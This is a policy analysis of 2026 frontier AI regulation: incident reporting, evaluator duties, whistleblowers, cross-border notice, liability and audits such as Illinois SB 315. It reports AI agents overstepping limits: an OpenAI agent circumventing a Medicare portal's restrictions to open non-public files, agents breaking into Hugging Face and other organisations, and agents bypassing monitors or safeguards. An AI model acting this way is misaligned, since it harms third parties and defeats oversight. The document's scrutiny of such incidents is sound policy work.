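| EU AI Act | Assess and mitigate systemic risk, but with an exclusion for research and testing | Documents the AI Office requests | Binding but narrow |
| EU Code of Practice | Manage risk throughout development | A detailed report around the time of release | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Follow a framework that covers internal use | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months | Binding but narrow |
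| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar summaries | Not yet in force |

The most thorough outside assessment of internal use so far was a voluntary pilot that METR ran in February and March 2026. It examined whether a company's own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and much non-public information, according to the event notice *Could Frontier Labs' Internal Agents Already Go Rogue?* California's office has no legal right to comparable access.

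### Evaluators have no duties of their own

SB 53 applies to companies that train frontier models, and the duties in Article 55 fall on providers, which develop models and place them on the market. Irregular and Trajectory Labs fit neither description when they test another company's model. These laws don't require an evaluator to check that its test environment is sealed, monitor the agents while they run, or tell anyone when an agent escapes. Developers can impose these duties by contract, and after 2026 most of them probably will, but the victim of a breach is not a party to that contract.

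This also weakens the duties that developers do have. If an evaluator notices an incident first and says nothing, California's reporting deadline for the developer does not start. An evaluator that depends on a handful of developers for its income has an obvious reason not to embarrass them or itself. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which outside evaluators work without uniform rules and face possible conflicts of interest.

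Some evaluators are trying to write such rules themselves. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to use evaluators who are independent of them, keep editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings. Those conditions would make an evaluator's conclusions more credible but would not protect third parties whose websites the evaluator's agents attack.

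Epoch's proposals come from an organisation in exactly that position. It wants three minimum standards for the evaluation industry, as Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, summarises them:

- informed consent before a test
- active monitoring during it
- full reporting afterwards

Asking for consent would have made a difference in the Trajectory case, because the task pointed the agents towards Epoch from the start and Trajectory had not asked Epoch's permission. It could not have protected the organisations that Claude broke into, because nobody had planned to involve them. To prevent accidents of that kind, the evaluator has to keep the agents contained. Trajectory now recommends strict isolation even for tests unrelated to hacking, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*.

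Monitoring is the most useful of the three, although it only shortens an attack that has already begun. AISI noticed data leaving its systems and had the incident under control within about an hour. Anthropic acknowledges that watching its tests in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner. Trajectory learned what its agents had done by reading the transcripts afterwards.

A legal duty would add most to reporting, since good intentions are least reliable when the news is bad. Neely is more optimistic about voluntary reporting. He points out that no regulator required Trajectory or Epoch to publish, and argues that each was honest because it knew the other would publish too. He compares this to the private bodies that set standards for ships and electrical goods long before governments did. The comparison is fair when the victim catches the agents in the act and has a research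 staff to write it up. Most of the victims in the Irregular cases were not in that position, and Google said nothing in public for months.

The grade for evaluators' own duties is "none" in both the EU and California. Epoch has proposed standards and Irregular has promised improvements, but an outsider could not hold an evaluator to either.

A badly written duty on evaluators could do harm. Trajectory is a small company, and heavy paperwork might leave the field to a few large contractors, when one contractor is already connected to many of the incidents. It would also be odd to punish the people who look for dangerous behaviour more readily than those who build the models. A short duty to notify the developer, the victim and a regulator after an agent escapes would avoid most of these problems, because it would require almost no work until then.

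### What employees can still report

Where companies don't have to report incidents, the state depends on someone inside choosing to do so. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had bypassed monitors or other safeguards. Many occurred in tests meant to provoke such behaviour, and Axios's sources knew of no tangible harm, but most of the results are not public.

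SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the statute, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

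The protected group is small and excludes contractors, the staff of evaluation firms, and engineers who work on something else but happen to see an alarming log. California's general whistleblower law covers far more employees, but it protects only reports of suspected violations of law. Someone who knew in May that agents were sharing messages without permission might have had no violation to report.

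The statute doesn't protect disclosures to the press either. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and published his criticisms in an essay and a podcast interview. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he mainly criticized the industry's safety culture, which he thought mattered more than any specific rule. An official who reads such an essay may learn where to investigate, but an argument about culture is hard to turn into a case under SB 53.

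The EU protects more kinds of people. In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online tool through which anyone with a professional connection to a model provider can report suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if they wish. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people from retaliation for reporting such breaches. It extends to contractors and to people who work for a company's suppliers, so it could cover an evaluator's staff. The directive would probably not help an engineer in San Francisco, because member states' national laws put it into effect and her employment contract probably falls under Californian law.

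Connecticut's focus on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers is sensible for a small state, because the state doesn't need staff who can evaluate models. But the law's practical reach is probably limited, because most people who see frontier models before release work outside Connecticut.

All these whistleblower protections also depend on what the surrounding rules cover. The EU protects people who report a breach of the AI Act, so if the Act's research exclusion covers a failed test, there may be no breach to report and therefore no protection. In California, an employee can report a danger instead of a breach, but the danger must be catastrophic. Whoever at Irregular could read the logs was best placed to report one of Anthropic's three incidents in April. That person had no protection under SB 53 and, on the narrower reading of the AI Act, might have had no breach to report in the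 EU.

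## Notice to victims abroad and liability: the Medicare portal breach

When a developer reports an incident, the report goes to a regulator in California or Brussels, but the victim may be on another continent. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The Australian government learned of it from an email twelve weeks later.

### Eighty-four days

On 18 June, during an internal evaluation, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines tried to use a portal that publishes aggregate statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The portal blocked some of its requests. The agent got round the restrictions, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Information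 Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The company said the models had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records.

OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past behaviour after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal. The email went to a public inbox where researchers normally report vulnerabilities, and staff check it only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Services Australia told the government's cyber-intelligence agency on 15 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach later that month.

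The email came 84 days after the breach, and OpenAI did not know about the breach for the first 54. A legal deadline for notice would have shortened only the remaining 30 days. Shortening the first 54 would have required better monitoring.

The choice of inbox is a little easier to defend than the delay. The address was sensible for a stranger reporting a flaw in the website, but OpenAI's own agent had already exploited the flaw. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. They had waited because they wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon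 told the committee OpenAI had learned it was better to give notice with partial information.

Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Its search for other incidents covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. Hardly any victim could afford such a search, and the developer holds the agents' records in any case.

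### Which law required the email?

Probably none did. The laws that come closest put the duty on somebody else, or send the report somewhere else:

| Law | Who must give notice | Who receives it | Difficulty in the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's Privacy Act | The organisation that holds the personal information | The privacy regulator and the people affected | OpenAI did not hold the data, and none of it is known to have been personal |
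| Australia's cybersecurity laws | Operators of critical infrastructure, and businesses that pay a ransom | The Australian government | The duties fall on the organisation under attack |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | Nobody was hurt, and the law requires no notice to victims |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable models | The AI Office and, where appropriate, authorities in EU countries | The harm doesn't clearly qualify, and Australia is not a recipient |

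Penalties under the Privacy Act for a serious interference with privacy can reach A$50 million or more, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Australia's Evolving Cyber Regulatory Landscape*. But the Act's notice duty is designed for a hospital or bank that loses its customers' records. If the agent had opened patient files, Services Australia would have had 30 days to assess the breach once it suspected one, but it could not have begun until somebody told it about the breach. Auditors found that Services Australia had processed only 27% of confirmed breaches on time between July 2019 and June 2025, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*.

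The Californian and European duties do fall on the developer, but wider definitions of a reportable incident would not have helped Australia much. A report to a home regulator reaches a foreign victim only if that regulator passes it on. California's office has no duty to do so, and the EU Act allows but doesn't require the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under confidentiality arrangements.

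OpenAI acknowledged in September that there was no established standard for what developers should disclose when models behave in unintended ways, according to the Israeli technology site CTech. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report and acknowledged that giving notice was currently at their discretion, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

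The grade for notice to foreign governments and victims is therefore "voluntary". Practice has improved. Kwon said that OpenAI had told New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours, and Anthropic said it would notify Australian authorities within days of detecting an incident. Either company could still go back to waiting a month without breaking a law.

### What Australia has proposed

On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would legislate to make frontier AI companies operating in Australia notify it of incidents "rapidly", allow independent evaluation of their models and maintain security controls. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government has not yet defined a frontier AI company, an incident or "rapidly". The bill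 is not due in parliament until 2027.

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the breach. One was to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents. Depending on the drafting, such a requirement could be far broader than California's, since an agent can misbehave without injuring anyone.

A parliamentary committee's final report went into more detail. It recommended clear reporting deadlines and "limited-use protections", which would stop regulators from using the information in a compulsory report to impose a penalty. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish the company on the evidence they found, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). This safe harbour is fairly limited, though regulators might struggle to show that they would have found the evidence without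 the report.

The plan may not require notice to private victims. The government's outline provides for notice to the government, which doesn't help an Australian company whose server an agent has entered unless an official or the developer tells the company. *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, an article on the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that the deadline would also cover notice to "affected parties". That would close the gap if the final law includes it.

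A second limit, which is harder to remove, is that the rules would apply only to companies that wish to operate in Australia, but an agent can reach an Australian server even if its developer has no business there. An Australian statute also wouldn't help a ministry in Chile. If countries legislated separately, a developer whose agents had affected 100 organisations could face dozens of different deadlines, and victims in countries without a law would still depend on the developer's goodwill.

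### Intent when nobody gave the order

The main American computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A prosecutor can't charge an AI agent, so the intention has to belong to a person or a company. Fischer and Presta write that when AI systems act by themselves, no clear responsible party can be identified. In the Medicare case, OpenAI has said that the agent was its own, so the difficulty would lie more in showing that anyone at OpenAI meant it to enter the portal without permission.

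The legal news site Above the Law takes a broader view of the Hugging Face attack, arguing that the models were trying to get into the company's systems on purpose and that this is what matters under the statute. This is a fair description of the agents' behaviour. But to accept the argument, a court would have to treat a program's aim as its developer's intention. When *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reviewed the law in August, no court had yet ruled on how to measure intent in such a case.

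Cohen and colleagues suggest relying on recklessness instead. A separate CFAA offence covers a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and as a result "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company might be reckless if it ran a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world. However, the original difficulty remains, because recklessness in this offence applies only to the damage and the access must still be intentional.

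The two cited precedents don't remove this difficulty either. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-replicating program had spread across university, government and military computers. He had not meant to cause damage, but he had written the program to enter other people's machines. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court let a CFAA claim proceed against Porsche, which had deliberately sent a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car. OpenAI, by contrast, would argue that it never intended its agent to enter the non-public part of the portal.

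The recklessness argument is also weaker for Medicare than for Hugging Face. In June, OpenAI's agents had the task of looking up health statistics, whereas in the Hugging Face case OpenAI had told its agents to hack something, though not that company. A prosecutor's best evidence might be that OpenAI staff had already seen agents using the internet without permission in late May, which suggests the company knew its controls could fail.

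A June 2026 presidential order directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA enforcement against people who use AI to break into computers. That may lead to more prosecutions, but it doesn't change what a prosecutor must prove.

Australian law has much the same problem. Its Criminal Code prohibits unauthorised access to restricted data, but the prosecution must prove that a person intended the access. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access navigating privacy and cybersecurity risks* describes this as difficult when a model acts outside its parameters. The evidence is also likely to be overseas. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company". In November the federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime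 and had not started a criminal investigation.

The government's review recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct that the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Australia already has an offence of this type for foreign bribery. Under such an offence, a court would examine the company's precautions rather than its intentions, which leave less evidence. Judges would still have to decide which precautions are reasonable, and the industry has no agreed standard for containing an agent.

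### What a claimant would have to prove

A victim can seek compensation without waiting for a prosecutor, and some civil claims don't require intent. Each of the main options has a different weakness.

Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation of the CFAA can sue, but they have to prove the violation, including that the access was intentional. The statute also bars claims for negligent software design, which would be the most natural claim against a developer that failed to control its agent.

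To succeed in negligence, the claimant must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. Since July 2026 it has been hard for a developer to argue that an agent breaking into a stranger's computer was unforeseeable. The claimant would need internal records to prove carelessness, and could seek them through the courts. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document the decision whenever they reduce safeguards, because a written risk analysis can be an effective defence. A poor analysis might help the claimant instead.

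Harm may be the hardest element for Services Australia to prove. Ministers described the impact as minor, and the obvious costs are investigating the breach and moving the statistics to a safer site. Courts in common-law countries are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss when the parties have no contract. A hospital patient injured by a similar breach would have a much more conventional claim.

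Australia recently created a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy. Only individuals whose own information was involved could use it, and they would have to show that the company acted intentionally or recklessly. The law firm Sparke Helmore warns that they might be unable to obtain evidence of what the company did.

**EU product liability.** The EU's revised rules treat software, including AI, as a product, and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence and, in technically difficult cases, can presume the defect or the causal link. Only individuals can claim, mainly for injury and for damage to private property or data, so a company such as Hugging Face or a government agency could not use these rules. A maker has a defence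 if it never placed the product on the market, which could well be true of a model in internal testing.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped people and companies that claimed a developer was at fault by letting courts presume that the fault led to what the AI system did. Claimants would usually still have had to prove the fault itself, so the withdrawal matters less for break-ins like this one, where the link between the agent and the damage is fairly clear.

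Liability is "binding but narrow" in the United States, the EU and Australia. Courts there can award damages, but statutory claims don't cover most of the break-ins so far, and negligence claims against frontier model developers remain largely untested.

### Channels between governments

Governments could also warn one another. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. It is likely to be most valuable when an escaped agent could be mistaken for a deliberate attack. If an American developer's agent got into a Chinese ministry's network, it would look a lot like espionage, and a quick explanation could prevent a dangerous response. But the channel is a political arrangement, and its announcement imposed no duty on any company. If a developer doesn't have to tell the US government what its agent did, American officials may not know enough to explain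 the incident to China.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in 2025. Its 29 criteria standardise how incidents are described, so that reports from different countries are comparable. If Australia, California and the EU all adopted it, a developer could give each of them much the same information, which would reduce the burden of separate national laws. But no government has to adopt the framework, and it doesn't require developers to report to anyone.

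The World Internet Conference lists the exchange of risk information across borders among the most evident gaps its survey found. A binding agreement to share this information is at least possible, because a convention adopted in 1986, after Chernobyl, already requires a state to notify other countries if a radioactive release from its territory may affect them. A similar treaty for AI would also need national laws that require developers to report incidents to their own governments first, including break-ins that hurt nobody.

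## Third-party audit: the Illinois law of 2026

Developers write their own safety frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports. An agency that receives only a summary usually can't tell whether it is accurate. An outside auditor with access to the company's records has a better chance of finding out. Illinois has passed the first US state law that requires frontier developers to hire one, but the requirement doesn't begin until 2028.

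### Compliance, claims and safety

People use the word "audit" for three jobs. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to add safeguards to any model that scores above 50. The developer then announces that its latest model scored 30.

- In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer ran the test and followed its own rule.
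- In an audit of claims, the auditor checks whether the model really scored 30, perhaps by running the test again.
- In a safety evaluation, outside experts test the model themselves. They might conclude that the developer's test misses the most dangerous kind of help, or that a score of 30 is already alarming.

A developer could pass both the compliance audit and the audit of claims with a dangerous model, because neither requires anyone to assess whether 50 was a sensible threshold. A developer with a harmless model could also fail the compliance audit by skipping half its procedures.

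Existing proposals differ in which of these jobs they cover. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* deals only with whether a company follows its framework. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, describes outside assessments mainly as a way to confirm a developer's evaluations and claims, "where appropriate".

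*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has the most demanding definition of an audit. The auditor must check a developer's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against outside standards, with deep access to non-public information. According to the paper, even the best current assessments of AI companies lack that kind of access, which is normal in more established industries.

### What the Illinois auditor examines

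Illinois's SB 315 applies the audit duty to large frontier developers, defined by the same compute and revenue thresholds as in California's law. They must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for completing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

The auditor examines whether the developer complies with Section 10 of the act. That section requires the developer to write and follow a safety framework, publish a transparency report on each new model, and send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

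The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections of the law, so the audit doesn't cover them directly. An auditor can still look at how a company handles incidents, because the framework has to describe this. Oddly, the legislature seems to have set a higher standard for a hypothetical federal rule than for its own, since a developer may follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the Illinois one only if the federal rule requires audits of incident reporting.

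SB 315 requires a compliance audit. It also requires a partial audit of the developer's claims, because an auditor can't judge compliance with the law's ban on false statements without checking some of what the developer has said. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer that published a wrong test score because of an honest mistake would still comply.

The act does not require a safety evaluation. A developer's transparency report must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing the model, but the developer could lawfully report that none were.

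The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but nobody has written an accepted set for frontier AI safety, and the act doesn't name a body to write one. Auditors will probably use general auditing methods, such as sampling records and interviewing staff, and assess the developer against its own framework.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge of them have real authority. This assessment may be the most useful part of the report. An outsider who interviewed OpenAI's leaders before the Hugging Face breach might have noticed that they had missed the significance of their agents' messages.

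### Who may audit, and who reads the report

The developer chooses its own auditor, and Illinois does not license auditors. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could presumably qualify by hiring a few specialists.

The act has two rules to keep the auditor independent. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the results. A developer can use the same auditor every year, and the act doesn't expressly prevent the auditor from selling it other services. The Attorney General could argue that a large consulting contract is a financial interest, but the phrase usually refers to things like shares and loans.

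Individual members of the audit team face a weaker rule. The report must list their conflicts of interest, but the act does not expressly exclude anyone who has one. A former employee of the developer who still owns shares in it, such as an engineer, might therefore be able to take part.

The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. This right clearly covers documents and probably covers logs, but it is less clear that it covers the model itself. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read the materials only on the developer's premises.

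State officials see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General. If officials ask to see the report, the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, so the legislature evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes. But the act gives them no direct right to one. Officials could try to get the full version through a lawsuit. The developer must keep it for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years.

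A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, and 0.015% for one that makes $20 billion. A developer could easily afford to pay, but it would also have to explain publicly why it had refused an audit.

A developer can be penalized for failing to follow its own framework, but not for an unfavorable audit report in itself. But the report may give the Attorney General evidence of such a failure, unless the developer has redacted the relevant part. The act sets no deadline for correcting deviations from the framework and no penalty for careless auditing.

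### What other governments have instead

Skadden describes the audit as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. California's SB 53 originally required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. An early version of the bill that became New York's RAISE Act also appears to have included a yearly audit, but the Act does not.

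California has since passed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a state register of them, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 requires the state to certify "independent verification organisations" by 1 January 2028, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). An earlier version of SB 813 would have made these organisations what a committee analysis for the California State Assembly called "super-auditors", responsible for judging whether a system went well beyond the legal minimum and reflected emerging best practice.

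SB 813 could therefore produce organisations that are able to evaluate a model's safety, which Illinois doesn't require. But neither California law obliges a frontier developer to hire anyone. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis of an early text, describes minimum standards for audits that other state statutes require, and SB 53 no longer requires one. Illinois has no register of auditors, so a developer there might sensibly pick its auditor from California's, since the Illinois duty to audit begins on the same day as California's deadline for certification.

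In November 2026 a panel of four experts appointed by California's governor proposed that companies undergo independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, and meet baseline standards set by the state (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These requirements would add the missing duty by covering the safety of the model as well as compliance. The proposal is not law, and legislators could not introduce bills based on it until they returned on 7 December.

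Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories commit to having qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models for systemic risks, which is closer to a safety evaluation than to a compliance audit. They may skip this testing in two main cases, when the model is about as safe as a suitable earlier model, or safer, and when they have searched properly for a qualified evaluator and found none.

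Both exceptions are reasonable, but they could remove much of the audit requirement. Developers release many models as modest updates, and they can argue that each update is no more dangerous than the previous version. The developer also runs the search for an evaluator, so it has some influence over whether it succeeds.

The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. That power is binding, and a developer can't choose its examiner. But the Commission uses it case by case, so a developer may go years without an examination.

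### The White House Accord and embedded evaluators

The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR, they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

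The word "or" means a company could satisfy the pledge by hiring either an auditor or an evaluator. An auditor might spend months inside a company checking whether it obeys its own rules, while an evaluator might spend two weeks testing one model. A signatory that hired neither would face embarrassment but no penalty under the Accord.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to embed evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company over a long period. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the pledge in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed it. An embedded evaluator could watch a company use an unreleased model from day to day, whereas an annual auditor has to reconstruct events from records. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.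 Embedding could in principle get close to the top level.

Whether it does depends on terms the companies have not settled. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) lists three open questions: who pays the evaluators, how much they can see and whom they report to.

The same article reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it is finalising contracts with outside assessors. One of the dismissed employees wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. That fear would matter whichever account is right, because an evaluator inside a company learns a good deal from conversations with staff, and no contract can guarantee that they will be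 frank.

| Mechanism | What the outsider examines | Who chooses the outsider | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance, and some claims | The developer | Enacted, begins in 2028 |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Compliance with state law; safety and risk | Whoever hires the auditor | Enacted, but nobody has to hire one |
| New York RAISE Act | No outside audit required | – | No duty |
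| EU Code of Practice | Safety of the model | The developer | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Commission's power to evaluate | Compliance and systemic risk | The Commission | Binding, but only case by case |
| White House Accord | Safety practices | The developer | Voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Not settled | The developer | Voluntary |
| UK AI Security Institute | Safety of the model | The institute tests if the developer agrees | Voluntary |

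Regular third-party audit is therefore graded "voluntary" in the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom. That will change in Illinois in 2028. Support for independent audits is much more widespread than laws requiring them. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

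### Access by invitation

METR's investigation at OpenAI in August 2026 is the best-known example of voluntary access, and it produced more public information about the Hugging Face breach than any legal duty did. But OpenAI set the terms, which excluded the company's response to the breach. The Next Web reports that the investigators analysed the evidence with a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. Using a model was sensible given the amount of material, but a model may be unreliable at assessing misbehaviour to which it is itself prone.

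An auditor under the Illinois law would have had some advantages over METR. The statute sets the audit's scope, so OpenAI could not have excluded its own response to the breach if its framework covered incidents. It could have redacted the published report, but not the material the auditor saw. But a yearly compliance check is not a substitute for investigating a particular event. METR published its findings about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach, while an annual auditor might not have reached the subject for many months and might then have given it only a page.

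Government institutes also depend on developers inviting them to test models. Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AISI before release, and British law did not require it to have the model tested or to explain its decision.

The decision shows that a developer can end a government's early access one model at a time. It doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 was unsafe, or that no other outsider had tested it. A duty like the one in Illinois would not have stopped the developer from ending access, because it doesn't require outside tests of a model. The EU Code might have led to outside tests by someone else, unless Anthropic could show that version 5.1 was similarly safe to an earlier model.

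### Too few auditors

The organisations that know how to examine a frontier developer are small. CNBC names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and notes that most evaluators are non-profits. If every developer needed a yearly audit and continuous evaluation from the same few groups, the work might be hurried or shallow. Singer and colleagues favour independent verification in their Carnegie report of November 2026, but they also write that California has to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

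The list of contributors to that report suggests how small the field is. Since working on it, one author has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. A fourth contributor, Conrad Stosz, works for Transluce and chairs AI Evaluator Forum. None of this is improper, but a rule that excluded everyone with past or likely future ties to a developer would leave very few people to do the audits.

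The shortage is a better argument against compulsory safety evaluations than against the Illinois audit. Only a small number of companies exceed both the compute and the revenue thresholds, so Illinois needs perhaps a dozen audits a year at most. More people can check whether a company followed its written procedures than can find out whether a model could help to build a weapon. A legal deadline also gives firms a much stronger reason to train people than voluntary pledges do. Singer and colleagues treat the verification ecosystem as something for policymakers to develop, and waiting for it to mature before requiring any audits could take a long time.

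### No agreed standard

Auditors also lack an agreed standard for what counts as safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to know whether test results are informative about a model outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said they become less accurate as systems become more complex, particularly when several agents interact. An auditor who certified a model as safe on such evidence could give the public false confidence.

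A compliance audit avoids most of this problem because it uses the developer's own framework as the standard. But a vague framework is easy to satisfy. If the developer promises "appropriate" testing, almost any testing will comply, and the auditor's recommendations under SB 315 cover how to comply better, not how to strengthen the promises. Audits could also give developers more reason to keep their frameworks vague.

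Singer and colleagues offer a reason to start anyway. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts too early may entrench ineffective rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks. They propose "trust but verify", which should produce the evidence for better rules later. This seems right, but it works only if the evidence reaches the people who write the rules. Illinois officials will see redacted reports, and the act doesn't require anyone to compare different companies' audits.

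### Exposure of secrets

An auditor with full access could leak what it learns. Details of how a developer guards its model weights would help a thief, and an account of a model's dangerous abilities might help a terrorist. Competitors would also like to know how a developer trains its models, and in a small auditing industry, the same auditor would probably work for several of them at once.

The Illinois law addresses confidentiality fairly thoroughly. The developer can keep all the documents on its own premises and bind the auditor to secrecy, and both the public and the state get a redacted report. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for access that is secure as well as deep. The METR investigation suggests that such access can work, since outsiders read a large amount of internal material at OpenAI's offices.

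The greater danger may be that a developer's security rules obstruct the audit. An auditor who may not take notes will struggle to compare what two managers said a week apart, and one who can't copy a log can't have a colleague check it. The act lets a developer impose "security protocols", and the only limit on how burdensome they can be is the auditor's general right to the materials it needs. A dispute over these protocols could last for weeks, and the act provides no quick way to settle it.

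### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The most serious objection to the Illinois model is the auditor's conflict of interest. A developer that dislikes its auditor's report can hire a different firm the next year. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR doesn't take payment for its work the way a commercial auditor would.

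Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare the situation with the collapse of the energy company Enron. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. They also cite research on financial auditing that found such incentives systematically bias auditors towards management. The ban on fees that depend on results would not have stopped Andersen, because an auditor can expect more work in return for being friendly without a contract saying so.

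Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, and their audits are still useful. But in most countries they answer to a regulator, follow detailed standards and risk lawsuits from investors. None of this applies to the Illinois auditor under SB 315.

Licensing would help by giving auditors something to lose if they are too lenient. California's panel proposes that the state license auditors and revoke the licence of any that lacks independence or expertise. It also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has a similar federal plan, in which the government would examine developers itself, accredit private verifiers, and eventually assign one verifier to each area of risk.

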